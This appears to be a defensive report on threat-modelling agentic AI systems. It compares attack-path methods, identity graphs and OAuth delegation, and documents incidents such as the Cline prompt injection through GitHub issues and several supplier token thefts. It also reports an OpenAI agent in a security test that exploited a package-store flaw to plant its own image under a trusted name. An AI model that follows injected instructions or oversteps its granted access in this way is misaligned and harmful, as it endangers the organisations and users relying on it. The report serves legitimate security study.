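for every (a, c) in R(t), there is some (a, c′) in F with c′ at least as strong as c.

To plant a backdoor in an image filter, for example, an attacker must be able both to add to the training data and to make small changes to the images the filter later checks. When researchers publish a new attack, the analyst can compare its requirements with the existing footprint without analysing the whole system again. The Intel team has built software that makes this comparison.

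The method also covers components the company cannot inspect. The analyst writes down what an attacker might have done to each component before it arrived, and must justify ruling anything out. The evidence might be records of how the supplier built it, the supplier's reputation, or research into a widely used model. The support agent's company could do this for its language model and ticket system, then revisit the assumptions if one of the suppliers reported a breach.

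A match doesn't prove that an attack path exists. If an employee can add to the training data and a customer can submit images, the combined footprint meets both requirements of the backdoor attack, even if neither person could carry it out alone. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues advise recording what each type of adversary could gain separately, which avoids this false match when the two don't cooperate. The method is also limited to attacks that someone has already broken down into requirements.

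None of the eight asset types is a credential. When the Intel team applied the method to a coding assistant, they added credentials, the project's files and the ability to run commands as assets. In their example attack, which involved several of these additions, the assistant fetched a malicious outside package in place of an internal one. Anyone applying the method to a company's agent should make similar additions, because the eight types alone would leave out the deployment role.

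### The support agent's ticket under each method

The shortest route in the support agent's company runs from a customer's ticket, through the agent's document search and an old credential, to the live product. The methods would contribute different things to finding it:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Result for the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider's scenarios | A system diagram and its entry points | Attack paths, then trees | A path from the ticket to the credential, if someone considers what the documents contain |
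| MAESTRO | Components sorted into layers | Threats in and across layers | Goal manipulation, data theft and lateral movement, which the analyst must join |
| OWASP's list of ten | Suspected or known problems | Names and advice | Goal hijack, and identity and privilege abuse |
| ATLAS | A known attack or incident | A sequence of known techniques | Prompt injection followed by later steps, if the analyst already suspects them |
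| Asset-centric method | Assets, capabilities and assumptions | Known attacks that are possible | Prompt injection, and theft of the credential if the analyst listed it as an asset |

Only Schneider's method has the analyst start with the ticket and trace the attack from there without knowing it in advance. The asset-centric method can find combinations, but only by matching them to known attacks. MAESTRO and OWASP's list are more useful for checking the result. For example, after finding the path through the documents, the company might notice from MAESTRO's fifth layer that it had never considered whether an attacker could alter the agent's logs.

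Even Schneider's zones cover only the part of the attack that falls within the agent's own working cycle. The customer could copy the credential from the agent's reply and use it without the agent. A team that stopped tracing at the last zone would record a leaked credential but miss the change to the live product. To find that change, the team would have to trace the attack beyond the last zone and know what the deployment role can do.

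### From OWASP's risks to an audit

AIUC-1 is a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. It has about fifty requirements, and an independent auditor certifies companies that meet them. A certificate lasts a year, with tests every quarter. The requirements set out what a company must be able to show, such as the list of services and MCP servers that an agent may reach.

In May 2026, OWASP published a crosswalk, a table that matches its ten risks to the requirements of the AIUC-1 standard in both directions. It also lists eight areas where the standard may need new or expanded requirements (OWASP, *AIUC-1*, 2026). According to Schneider, a match is primary if the requirement directly addresses the risk, and secondary if it only helps. Logging is a primary match for memory poisoning, which is hard to notice without records, but only a secondary match for goal hijack, where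 prevention comes first.

The crosswalk comes with the caveat that it "identifies relevance, not sufficiency". In the MCP tree, for example, the risk of a malicious server leads to a requirement to check suppliers of AI models. A company could meet that requirement without checking who wrote an MCP server. Likewise, the support agent's company could give an auditor an accurate list of the services its agent may reach, including the document store, while the old credential remained in that store.

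The requirements to prevent unauthorised actions and to restrict unsafe tool calls are each a primary match for six of the ten risks. Implementing them badly would therefore undermine many of the matches, but Schneider warns that the number of risks a requirement matches does not show whether it blocks a particular attack path.

Four of the eight gaps had no requirement in May: secure communication between agents, proof of an agent's identity and a way to shut it down, containment of spreading failures, and control over which tools exist and what agents do with them. The other four needed broader versions of existing requirements on the origin of components, monitoring inside the agent's software, excessive costs, and the format of data entering and leaving the model.

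The standard changes every quarter, and the July 2026 release filled some of these gaps. Recording each tool call became a core control, which applies by default. Fingerprints for tool descriptions and signed messages between agents became supplemental controls, which an auditor checks only if the company includes them. The standard still lacked a control for emergency shutdown of agents. Schneider therefore advises building the tree first and using it to decide what the audit should cover. A company that starts from the standard's default requirements could later remove a control that only the tree had called for.

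### Comparisons on real and test systems

No published study appears to compare these methods on the same live agentic system. Schneider's evidence comes from consulting work, and Leath and Huang's from scanning dozens of agents' code with their own tool. Schneider also cites a 2024 study by Broccia and colleagues, which found that practitioners understand attack trees that include defences and consider them useful. The finding supports drawing the trees but doesn't show that a team using the zones would find more attacks.

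The closest comparison involving MAESTRO is in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), which studies a protocol that lets agents make payments on people's behalf. The paper used MAESTRO to compile 48 threats, then used a language-model tool to produce STRIDE analyses of five versions of the system. The STRIDE analyses fully covered 19 of the threats, partly covered 13 and missed 16. Two outside reviewers agreed, after settling one disagreement, that all 16 missed threats were valid and distinct.

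STRIDE was measured against MAESTRO's list of threats, so it could beat MAESTRO only by finding a threat not on that list, and it found none. The result therefore doesn't show that MAESTRO finds 50% more threats than STRIDE. The researchers ran the STRIDE tool only once for each version, and a human analyst might have done better or worse. They also had no public deployment to study.

The comparison counted separate threats, but *Beyond the Mandate* also describes how some of them combine. In one scenario, a rival shop runs a tool server on a shared payments platform:

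| Weakness | Whose system | What the rival gains |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agents do not check which server answers a request | The shopping agents', on the shared platform | Details of live transactions |
| The credentials provider does not check the caller's role | The credentials provider's | Use of functions reserved for that provider |

The attacker needs both weaknesses. Measuring how often each method led analysts to such combinations would be a better test of how well it finds attack paths than the count of 48.

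In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested three other methods on a real company's system. The system reads customers' emails and writes market reports, so it takes in strangers' text, as the support agent does. Two of the methods identified prompt injection. None identified threats from the software supply chain or from giving a model too much freedom to act, although one uses attack graphs.

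These omissions matter because the later steps of an attack chain often rely on outside components and excessive freedom. But Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues examined only the parts of the system that used a language model and the data flowing into and out of them, which may have hidden some longer attack paths whichever method they used. Seven members of the company's development team rated the methods after reading a report on the results, but did not apply them. One said the team would not have noticed on its own that data could leak through cloud services.

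So far, most of the evidence that Schneider's method, MAESTRO and the asset-centric method help find attack paths comes from their developers' own reports. A fairer test would be to give several teams the same system with known attack paths built in, as AISI did for AI models in its earlier ranges, and count how many each team found.

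## How identity-based models show what an agent can reach

A credential that an agent finds in a document can let an attacker reach systems far beyond the agent. The attacker's reach depends on what the credential's owner can do, which other identities that owner can use, and what those identities can do in turn. Security teams map these relationships with an identity graph, a type of attack graph whose nodes are people, agents, accounts, credentials and resources. Most of the arrows between nodes are permissions that work as intended, so an attacker can follow a path to the live product without exploiting a software flaw.

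### From permissions to effective access

Four kinds of arrow cover most of the ways one identity can use another:

| Arrow | What it means | In the support agent's company |
|---|---|---|
| Can log in as | Holds a password, session or key for an account | The agent's software → the agent's account |
| Can read the key of | Can open a place where someone left another identity's credential | The agent's account → the deployment role, through the old document |
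| Can take on the role of | The system lets one identity switch to another | The release pipeline's account → the deployment role |
| Acts for | Has another identity's permission to do something on its behalf | The agent → an employee who asked it to search |

Ordinary permissions, such as the right to read a folder, then connect identities to resources. An identity's effective access is everything it can reach directly or through other identities it can take on:

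E(x) = all resources r for which the graph contains a path from x to r.

The support agent's listed permissions are answering tickets, searching documents and proposing code changes. Its effective access also includes the live product, because it can read the deployment role's key. The unmodified round-by-round procedure for attack graphs finds this access.

An "acts for" arrow needs a limit. If Alice, an employee, lets the agent read her calendar, the agent does not gain her right to approve invoices, so treating the arrow as full control would exaggerate the agent's reach. The graph should assume full control if Alice gives the agent her password.

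### Heat-ray and the identity snowball

The idea comes from research on office networks. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) describes what it calls an identity snowball attack. When Alice logs in to a computer, it keeps a temporary proof of her identity so she doesn't have to enter her password for every service. An intruder who controls the computer can use that proof to act as Alice on every machine she administers. Other people log in to those machines, so the intruder gains their identities too and repeats the process, all while the login system works as designed.

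Heat-ray, the Microsoft team's program, builds a graph of machines, accounts and account groups. The arrows show which machines each account logs in to, which groups it belongs to, and which machines each account or group administers. The team tested it on eight and a half days of data from one large organisation in March 2007. The graph had 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and more than 4.5 million arrows.

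The researchers then picked 1,000 machines at random from those that somebody had logged in to. From 981 of them, an intruder could have reached more than 1,000 other machines. This count assumes people will keep logging in to the same machines. But even if every credential vanished immediately after login and no login recurred, an intruder starting from the median machine could have reached more than 700 others within a day.

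Heat-ray looks for a small set of arrows whose removal would split the graph into large separate parts. In effect, it tries to minimise

cost of the arrows removed ÷ number of pairs of machines separated.

The cost is the disruption to people's work, since an administrator who loses the right to upgrade a server may be unable to do the job. Nobody could set this cost by hand for millions of arrows, so Heat-ray estimates it from the changes that an administrator accepts or rejects. Dunagan and colleagues compared the result with simpler rules:

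| Changes made | Sampled machines that could still lead to more than 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| None | 981 of 1,000 |
| One round of Heat-ray | 453 |
| Ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |
| Withdraw administrative rights from the groups with the widest reach | Over 503 |
| Limit the accounts with the widest reach to one machine each | Over 776 |
| Both of these rules | Over 240 |

The first round involved only 78 changes. Nine removed administrative rights from large groups, and 69 dealt with automated scripts that logged in to many machines with a powerful account. A company that lets an agent work on many systems through one administrator's account would recreate the problem with the scripts.

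The number of permissions removed is a poor measure of progress. The rule for groups withdrew rights from 167 groups, seven more than Heat-ray did in ten rounds. Heat-ray also changed scripts and logins, so the combined rules are a fairer comparison, but they still left about six times as many dangerous starting points as Heat-ray did.

These figures were calculated from one organisation's graph, not measured in attempted attacks, and a firewall might have blocked some of the routes. Ten rounds of choosing changes took less than three hours, excluding the time needed to carry them out, and produced 1,745 acceptable changes out of 9,000 proposals.

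### BloodHound and attack path management

Andy Robbins, Rohan Vazarkar and Will Schroeder released BloodHound, a free tool for mapping such routes, in 2016. It draws a graph of Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many companies use to manage accounts and computers, and can find the shortest path from an ordinary employee's account to control of the whole network. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems, could use the graph to plan a route, and defenders could use it to find the permissions that allow it.

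A single search is soon out of date, and closing the shortest path may leave another only one step longer. In attack path management, the team repeatedly maps identities, ranks the paths, removes the worst and checks again. SpecterOps (2025), the company behind BloodHound, adds that the team should understand why paths appear. For instance, revoking one old key helps less than finding out why engineers paste keys into documents. SpecterOps sells products for this work, so its support for the practice is weaker evidence than Heat-ray's measurements.

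According to SpecterOps, these programmes almost always focus on restricting access to the most privileged identities. Dunagan and colleagues had argued that this was not enough in a large organisation, because losing thousands of ordinary desktops would also be unacceptable. The support agent would not appear on a list of privileged identities either. A team working backwards from the deployment role would find the agent only if the team's graph included the key in the document.

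### The confused deputy

An agent can also give a user access they should not have, even if no one steals a credential. Norm Hardy described this problem in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics, and the same directory contained the billing records. A user asked the compiler to save output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records. The user did not have permission to change them, but the compiler used its own permission to carry out the request.

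An agent that serves many people is prone to the same mistake. It has permissions of its own and takes requests from users with different permissions, and all those requests reach the model as text. Consider a document store with ten folders. Alice may read two of them, and the agent's account may read all ten. If the store checks only the agent's account, Alice can reach all ten folders by asking the agent. If U is the set of folders Alice may read and A is the set the agent may read, the safer rule is to allow only those in both:

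| What the document store checks | Folders Alice can reach through the agent |
|---|---|
| The agent's account only: A | 10 |
| Both Alice and the agent: U ∩ A | 2 |

The document store has to enforce this rule, because a prompt injection could override an instruction telling the model to respect Alice's permissions.

The rule becomes harder to apply when the agent serves several people at once. Suppose Bob may read folders 2, 3 and 4, and Alice may read 1 and 2. An agent answering in a chat channel they share can safely use only folder 2. If it uses all four, Alice can learn what is in folders 3 and 4, which only Bob may read. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) gives the example of a channel with twelve members and asks whose permissions should apply. The foundation, which develops login standards, says that current frameworks have no way to represent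 this. Using only the folders that everyone may read is safest, but twelve people could easily have none in common.

The support agent is an even more awkward case, because a customer has no right to read any internal folder. Under the strict rule, the agent could not use any internal document to answer a ticket. The company would need to set aside documents that any customer may see and limit the agent's account to those. This would also close the route through the old credential, unless one of the approved documents contained it.

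Checking both identities does not protect what Alice herself is allowed to read. If she asks the agent to summarise an email containing a prompt injection, the attacker may still reach her two folders and, if one of them contains a key, whatever that key opens. The agent's memory needs the same checks as the folders, because otherwise the agent could save something from Bob's folder and later repeat it to Alice.

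### How OAuth passes on permission

For the document store to check both Alice and the agent, the request has to identify them both. OAuth, the usual standard for giving one application limited access to another, can provide the basis for this. In a typical case:

1. The agent's software sends Alice to a login service and states what access it wants.
2. Alice logs in there and approves the request, so the agent never sees her password.
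3. The login service issues a token to the agent's software.
4. The software presents the token to the document store, which checks it before allowing access.

Some tokens are signed records that the store can read, while others are random strings that it has to look up. A token for Alice's search might contain or point to this information:

| Field | Example | What it tells the document store |
|---|---|---|
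| Issuer | The company's login service | Who vouches for the token |
| Subject | Alice | Whose permission the agent is using |
| Actor | The support agent | Who is making the request |
| Audience | The document store | Where the token is valid |
| Scope | Read documents | What type of action Alice approved |
| Expiry | Five minutes from now | When the permission ends |

Basic OAuth does not require a separate actor field. The OAuth Token Exchange extension, published in 2020, defines this field for cases where one party acts on behalf of another. The OpenID Foundation considers this "on-behalf-of" pattern a starting point, but says current versions often lack the detail that agents need.

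The scope in the example, "read documents", does not name any folders, so the store still has to look up which folders Alice and the agent may each read. If it accepts the token and then checks only the agent's account, Alice can again reach all ten folders, even though the token identifies her correctly.

The token also doesn't record why the agent made the request. If the agent ran the search because of instructions injected through a stranger's email, the log will accurately show that the agent was acting for Alice, but not that the stranger prompted the search.

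Delegation becomes harder to follow when agents pass work to each other. The OpenID Foundation describes a request that goes from a person to a personal agent, then to a specialised agent and finally to an outside service's agent. The last system may see only the final agent, not the person or the agents in between. OAuth Token Exchange can list earlier actors, but under its rules the list is for information only, and services should base access decisions on the subject and the current actor.

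The foundation recommends that each step in such a chain reduce the agent's rights. If R₀ is what Alice may do and Rₖ is what the agent at step k may do for her, then every step should satisfy

Rₖ ⊆ Rₖ₋₁,

which means that no agent can do more for Alice than the one that gave it the task. Without this rule, rights can accumulate. If one agent has access to email and another to financial systems, an attacker who can impersonate both has access to everything.

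### When people share credentials with agents

Many people skip delegation and give the agent their own password, key or logged-in session. The OpenID Foundation calls this the most pressing security threat to agent systems. Its members report that private equity firms let AI assistants use partners' credentials to read email and files during acquisitions, and that insurers' agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The foundation gives no company names or counts, so it is unclear how common the practice is.

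Sharing a credential changes almost everything the graph would say about the agent:

| | Alice's own credential | A token that names Alice and the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who appears in the log | Alice | The agent, acting for Alice |
| What the agent can reach | Everything that Alice's login opens | What she approved, on one service |
| How to stop the agent | Change Alice's password or end her sessions | Revoke the agent's token |
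| How long access lasts | Until someone changes or revokes it | Minutes, if the company sets it that way |

After an attack, investigators may be unable to tell whether Alice or the agent took an action. Alarms for unusual behaviour also become less useful, because Alice's account now combines her activity with that of software that may make thousands of requests an hour. The foundation's most important recommendation is to give agents their own identities. NIST's *Back to the Future* also recommends this, and adds that companies should link each agent's identity to the person or system operating it.

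An agent with its own identity can still have a dangerous credential. NIST notes that people often leave long-lived keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Members of the OpenID Foundation found agent tokens in live systems that lasted four months, while the foundation recommends lifetimes of minutes for most tasks. The ransomware attack that Unit 42 investigated took less than a day, so even a one-day token would have outlasted it.

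A company can also tie a token to a secret key, so that a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. The standard for this is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). It does not help if the attacker has hijacked the agent, because the agent can still prove that it holds the key.

### NIST's project and the proposed standards

The concept paper from Booth and colleagues drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has since opened an online resource hub, but the NCCoE has not yet published a draft project description and is still asking whether a working demonstration or something else would be most useful. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* describes the original aim as a practical guide that NIST would develop in its laboratories using commercially available products.

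Related guidance has progressed faster. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. In October, it published a post titled *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The US government has no unified system for identifying AI agents across its agencies, an official named Doug Cossa said in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

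In NIST's view, companies can already do much of what agents need with existing standards, while newer ones fill particular gaps:

| Standard | What it adds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Limited permission without sharing a password | In use |
| SPIFFE | An identity that running software can prove without a permanent secret | In use |
| DPoP | Protection against someone using a copied token | Available |
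| Rich Authorization Requests | More precise permissions than a broad scope | Available |
| Transaction Tokens | Information about the original request, carried through a chain of services | In development |
| WIMSE | Software identities that work across several systems | In development |

The support agent's company could use more precise permissions to replace "read documents" with a short list of folders. Transaction Tokens would matter more if the company added agents for billing or refunds.

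No standard defines what counts as one agent. Booth and colleagues asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task. The OpenID Foundation separates five things that people tend to treat as one: the agent's code, the running copy, its instructions and context, the holder of the credential, and the person it acts for. If ten copies of the support agent share one account, the identity graph has one node for all of them, and the company cannot cut off a hijacked copy without stopping the other nine.

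Trust between organisations is also unresolved, because a valid signature shows who issued a token but not whether a company should trust the issuer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), an earlier OpenID Foundation white paper, counted delegated authority among the complex long-term questions. In its response to NIST, the foundation proposes signed descriptions of agents and tools, with agreed authorities to vouch for them, and recommends its own OpenID Federation standard as one way to do this. The foundation has an interest in promoting its own standard, but the problem exists whichever standard companies adopt.

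### Forgotten keys and changing permissions

The graph can show an agent's effective access only through the credentials it includes, and forgotten keys are the most obvious omission. A program that reads the company's account directory will find the deployment role but not the copy of its key in an old document. The Hacker News' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Rules of Lateral Movement* (2026) cites research by Token Security, an identity security vendor, which found that agentic chatbots relied on credentials written into their settings or code, instead of OAuth, for 51% of their external actions. Nobody had used 65% of those agents since the day they were created. These percentages may not apply elsewhere, but an unused agent with a working key still belongs on the graph. The company therefore has to search documents, code and logs for credentials and add what it finds.

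An attacker can also add arrows to the graph during an attack. Someone who gains the right to create accounts can make one that is missing from a graph drawn before the attack. Agents collected further credentials as they went in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. The company cannot list a key that does not exist yet, but it can record who can create one. If the deployment role can issue keys for other accounts, the graph should show those accounts as within the role's reach.

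Temporary permissions cause a different error, because a snapshot of current permissions can miss them. Suppose the support agent obtains a five-minute token once an hour to read the documents. A snapshot taken at a random moment has a one-in-twelve chance of recording that token, even though the agent can read the documents every hour. The OpenID Foundation recommends temporary permissions because they leave attackers less to steal. To map them correctly, the company has to record what the agent can obtain on request as well as what it holds now.

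Heat-ray handled changing logins in a similar way, by ignoring when each login happened and assuming it would happen again. This overstates some risks but prevents the timing of data collection from hiding a route. A right that needs a person's approval could have a separate type of arrow. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start approving them by reflex. If that happens, the company should treat the arrow as open.

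The data may also be wrong. Heat-ray checked machines' administrative rights only periodically, and a machine under an attacker's control could have reported them falsely. Dunagan and colleagues took login records from the central login service, where a compromised machine could not alter them. A company mapping its agents could likewise rely on the services that issue and check tokens rather than on the agents' own reports.

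Tokens held by other organisations are the hardest to map. A company that connects an outside service to its customer database knows that it issued a token, but it usually can't see where the supplier keeps the token or which of the supplier's staff and agents can read it. In 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Salesloft's Drift chat service to enter the systems of Drift's customers. The support agent's company can draw each supplier as a single node with every right it has granted that supplier, and assume that anyone who breaks into the supplier gains all those rights.

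## How pipelines and third-party services extend an attack path

An identity graph shows what each credential gives access to, but an attacker does not always need a credential. Someone with no rights in a system may still be able to supply input that a pipeline processes with its own rights. An intruder at a third-party supplier can also steal and use the credentials that a company has given the supplier's service.

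### Four questions for each stage of a pipeline

To trace a path through a pipeline, an analyst can ask four questions about every stage:

1. Who can put something in? This includes the authors of outside packages and anyone who can alter files left from earlier runs, as well as people who submit work on purpose.
2. Which identity processes it? The account that does the work often has more rights than the person who supplied the input.
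3. What can that identity change? Files that the stage saves for later runs count, as well as its intended output.
4. Who trusts the result? Whoever does is the next place to look.

For the support agent's company, the answers are:

| Stage | Who can put something in | Which identity processes it | What it can change | Who trusts the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering tickets | Any customer | The agent's account | Replies and proposed edits | The build server |
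| Building and testing | The agent, staff and authors of outside packages | The build server's account | The finished software and saved files | The release stage |
| Release | The build server | The deployment role | The live product | Every customer |

The pipeline's first stage takes in text from a single customer, and its last stage produces output that every customer relies on. Each stage has more power than the one before, so a check that is strict enough for a proposed edit may be far too weak for a release.

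### The Cline release of February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about 5 million installations. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of its command-line tool. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains what happened. Eight days before the release, the security researcher Adnan Khan had described the likely route in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026).

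In December 2025, Cline's developers added an agent to their project on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code. The agent sorted and answered issues, the reports that users file about bugs. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent could run commands on the computer that processed it. Cline later concluded that this effectively let every GitHub user run commands on that computer.

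The agent's permissions otherwise looked modest, since it could read the project's code and reply to issues but could not change the code or publish anything. However, its job shared a cache with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. A cache stores files so that later runs don't have to download them again. The nightly job used packages from this cache and held the credentials for publishing Cline.

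The answer to the third question is therefore that the issue-sorting job could change replies to issues and, surprisingly, the cache. The fourth question leads to the nightly job, which trusted the cache, and from there to every developer who installed Cline's updates.

| Link | Weakness | Whose system | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue to agent | Prompt injection and a broad permission to run commands | Cline's project on GitHub | Control of the issue-sorting job |
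| Agent to nightly job | A cache shared by jobs with different rights | Cline's project on GitHub | Control of the nightly job |
| Nightly job to credentials | Publishing credentials within reach of unchecked files | Cline's project on GitHub | The right to publish as Cline |
| Credential to release | A token that Cline had failed to revoke | Cline's account at npm, a public package registry | An unauthorised release |

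Cline had protected its production releases better than its nightly ones. The production job did not use the cache, and a maintainer had to approve each release. But the nightly credentials could also publish production versions, because two of the registries tied a credential to the publisher instead of the product, and on npm the nightly and production versions belonged to the same package. A reviewer who examined only the production pipeline could have judged it safe.

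The evidence is strongest for the last link. Khan tested the prompt injection on a copy of the project, and it worked every time. Khan also found signs that someone had tampered with the real cache between 31 January and 3 February, but could not tell whether that intruder got in through the issue-sorting agent, though that was the most obvious route. Cline's post-mortem describes the same route but does not identify the intruder.

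Khan had reported the problem privately to Cline on 1 January and tried several more times to reach the company. Cline acted only after Khan published the details on 9 February. It removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token. Staff checked a management page that showed no active tokens but did not list the exposed one. The next day, an anonymous emailer told Khan that stolen credentials still worked. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all.

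The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours. It installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, and was otherwise identical to the previous release. Cline reports that it delivered no malicious code and exposed no user data. The harm was low because of what the intruder chose to publish. They could have used the same token to deliver malicious software to everyone who installed that version.

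A similar failure had worse results in October. Attackers used a leaked key that nobody had revoked to steal GitHub tokens and publish a malicious package, which stole credentials and installed a backdoor (The Hacker News, *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens*, 2026).

Cline now tests whether an old credential still works instead of relying on a management page. It has also stopped using long-lived npm tokens, and every new version carries a signed record of the source code and pipeline run that produced it. This record would expose a release made outside the pipeline, as in February, but not one made by an authorised run that used tampered files. Cline's decision to stop using caches in its publishing jobs is therefore just as important.

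### Replaced content in OpenAI's package store

In July 2026, an agent at OpenAI replaced content under a trusted name in an internal package store. OpenAI had set up the store, a product called Artifactory, so that agents in its research environment could install software without contacting public registries directly. This reduced the agents' contact with the internet but made many workloads depend on one store.

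Starting on 9 July, an agent taking a security test used an unknown flaw in how Artifactory kept copies of container images, which are packages that hold a program and the files it needs to run. The flaw let the agent store its own image under the name of a trusted one. The agent wanted the test's target computer to load this image, which would have let it run commands there and complete its task.

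| Question | Answer for the package store |
|---|---|
| Who could put something in? | An agent that was only supposed to fetch packages |
| Which identity processed it? | The store's own software, which fetched the agent's image from an outside account |
| What could that identity change? | The copy that later requests for the trusted image would receive |
| Who trusted the result? | Any workload that asked for the image by name |

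OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any workload fetched or ran the replacement. It also says the episode was not part of the route into Hugging Face. The agent had completed the earlier steps, but the last one remained only a possible attack path. A threat model should still include that step, because it only required a test to start or restart a target computer at the wrong time.

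Cline's pipeline had a related weakness. Its nightly job reused cached packages only if their label matched the project's current package list, but the label did not depend on the cached files' contents. A digital fingerprint of the files would reveal a replacement, but only if the fingerprint comes from somewhere the attacker cannot alter. An attacker who controls a store that supplies both the image and the fingerprint can replace both.

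### How a supplier's tokens become a route to its customers

When a company connects an outside service to its email or customer records, the service usually receives an OAuth access token. It may also receive a refresh token, which lets it obtain new access tokens without asking anyone to log in again. The service has to store these tokens so that it can work when no user is present. Making access tokens expire after five minutes gives little protection if a thief also has the refresh token.

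A supplier with many customers may keep all their tokens in the same place. Each customer has granted limited access, but an intruder who can read the store gains everything that any of the tokens opens. If token tᵢ gives access to the resources E(tᵢ), the intruder's reach is

E(t₁) ∪ E(t₂) ∪ … ∪ E(tₙ),

where n is the number of tokens. This makes the supplier worth far more effort than any one customer would be.

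If a company has connected 40 services, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach that year is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. Real breaches are not fully independent, because suppliers often share suppliers of their own. Years with several breaches are therefore more likely than they would be if breaches were independent.

### The Salesloft Drift theft of August 2025

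Drift is a chat service, owned by Salesloft, that companies put on their websites. Many of these companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, and in August 2025 attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy those records.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, give Google's account of the theft. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* adds what investigators from Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, found at the supplier:

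| When, in 2025 | Weakness | Whose system | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to June | Not explained | Salesloft's GitHub account | Source code and the ability to add a guest user |
| After that | Not fully explained | Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud | Customers' tokens |
| 8 to 18 August | Stolen tokens that still worked | Customers' Salesforce accounts | Customer records and support cases |
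| After each export | Credentials left in those records | Customers' own | Possible access to their cloud services |

People carried out this theft, and neither account attributes any of it to AI agents. Google attributes it to a hacking group it tracks as UNC6395. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* reports that the group used a Python program to repeat the process at each organisation. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

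The attackers did not need a flaw in Salesforce. They mainly wanted credentials, and searched the copied records for cloud keys and passwords. Any credentials in a customer's support cases could therefore be used to start another attack. The support agent's company faces the same risk if its customers paste passwords into tickets.

The intrusion at Salesloft began on 22 March, more than four months before the earliest known use of the tokens. During that time, a Drift customer could have checked its Salesforce logs every day and found nothing wrong. That September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account. Mandiant's final summary says they used GitHub access tokens to look for secrets, some of which they took, but this does not establish how they first got in.

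Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. In its notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the two services but did not tell them that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Salesloft also indicated at first that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to the service as potentially compromised.

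Google found that on 9 August the attackers also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Those tokens gave access only to accounts that someone had connected to Drift. The theft would have been much worse if each token had given access to a whole organisation.

### Context AI and Vercel in 2026

In a 2026 case, an AI supplier's token led much further into an organisation. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, reported in April that an intruder had entered its internal systems after a compromise at Context AI (Vercel, 2026). A Vercel employee used Context AI's product, which let AI agents act in a user's other applications.

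Context AI's *Security Update* (2026) describes the same connection from the supplier's side. In March, the company stopped an intrusion into its cloud environment. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' tokens.

| Link | Weakness | Whose system | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Stored tokens within an intruder's reach | Context AI's | Access that users had granted to its agents |
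| Employee's account | A broad permission, which the employee granted by choosing "Allow All" | Vercel's Google Workspace | The employee's Google account, then their Vercel account |
| Internal systems | Access that led from the employee's account to other systems | Vercel's | Stored settings for customers' applications |
| Customers' settings | Secrets that customers had not marked as sensitive | Vercel's, holding customers' data | Keys and passwords for customers' other services |

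Vercel writes that the incident originated at Context AI, while Context AI points to Vercel's settings, which appear to have let an employee grant such broad access. These explanations are compatible, and this attack needed both weaknesses. The stolen token would have given the attacker much less access if Vercel had blocked the grant, and the broad grant would have remained an unexploited risk if Context AI had protected the token.

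Vercel was not a customer of Context AI. The employee had signed up for a consumer product with a work account, so the supplier would have appeared in a list of the outside applications that staff had connected to Google Workspace, but not in a list of Vercel's contracts. Drift's customers, by contrast, had generally chosen to put the service on their websites and could name it when they received the notice.

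Vercel says the breach affected a limited group of customers, plus a small number it identified later, but gives no total. It closed the incident on 16 October. It warned customers that deleting their Vercel projects would not make them safe, because a stolen password would still work at the service that accepted it. They had to replace the password at that service.

### From a supplier's key to a software marketplace

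An attack that began at Fireworks AI in autumn 2026 passed through both a supplier and a software distribution channel. Fireworks runs AI models for other companies, and on 6 October it found that someone had used its internal credentials without permission. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the breach affected at least three customers.

One affected company was Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks. The key gave access to traces, which are detailed records of what coding agents had done. Some traces still contained credentials.

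On 29 October, the attacker used one of those credentials to place a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the cache behind Cursor's extension marketplace. Rojas (2026) reported in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* that the copy was available for about 11 hours and exposed up to 5,000 developers to an attempted backdoor. Cancelling the key that Cursor had given Fireworks would not have stopped this step, because the attacker already had another credential from the traces. Cursor would have had to find and replace every working credential in the exposed records.

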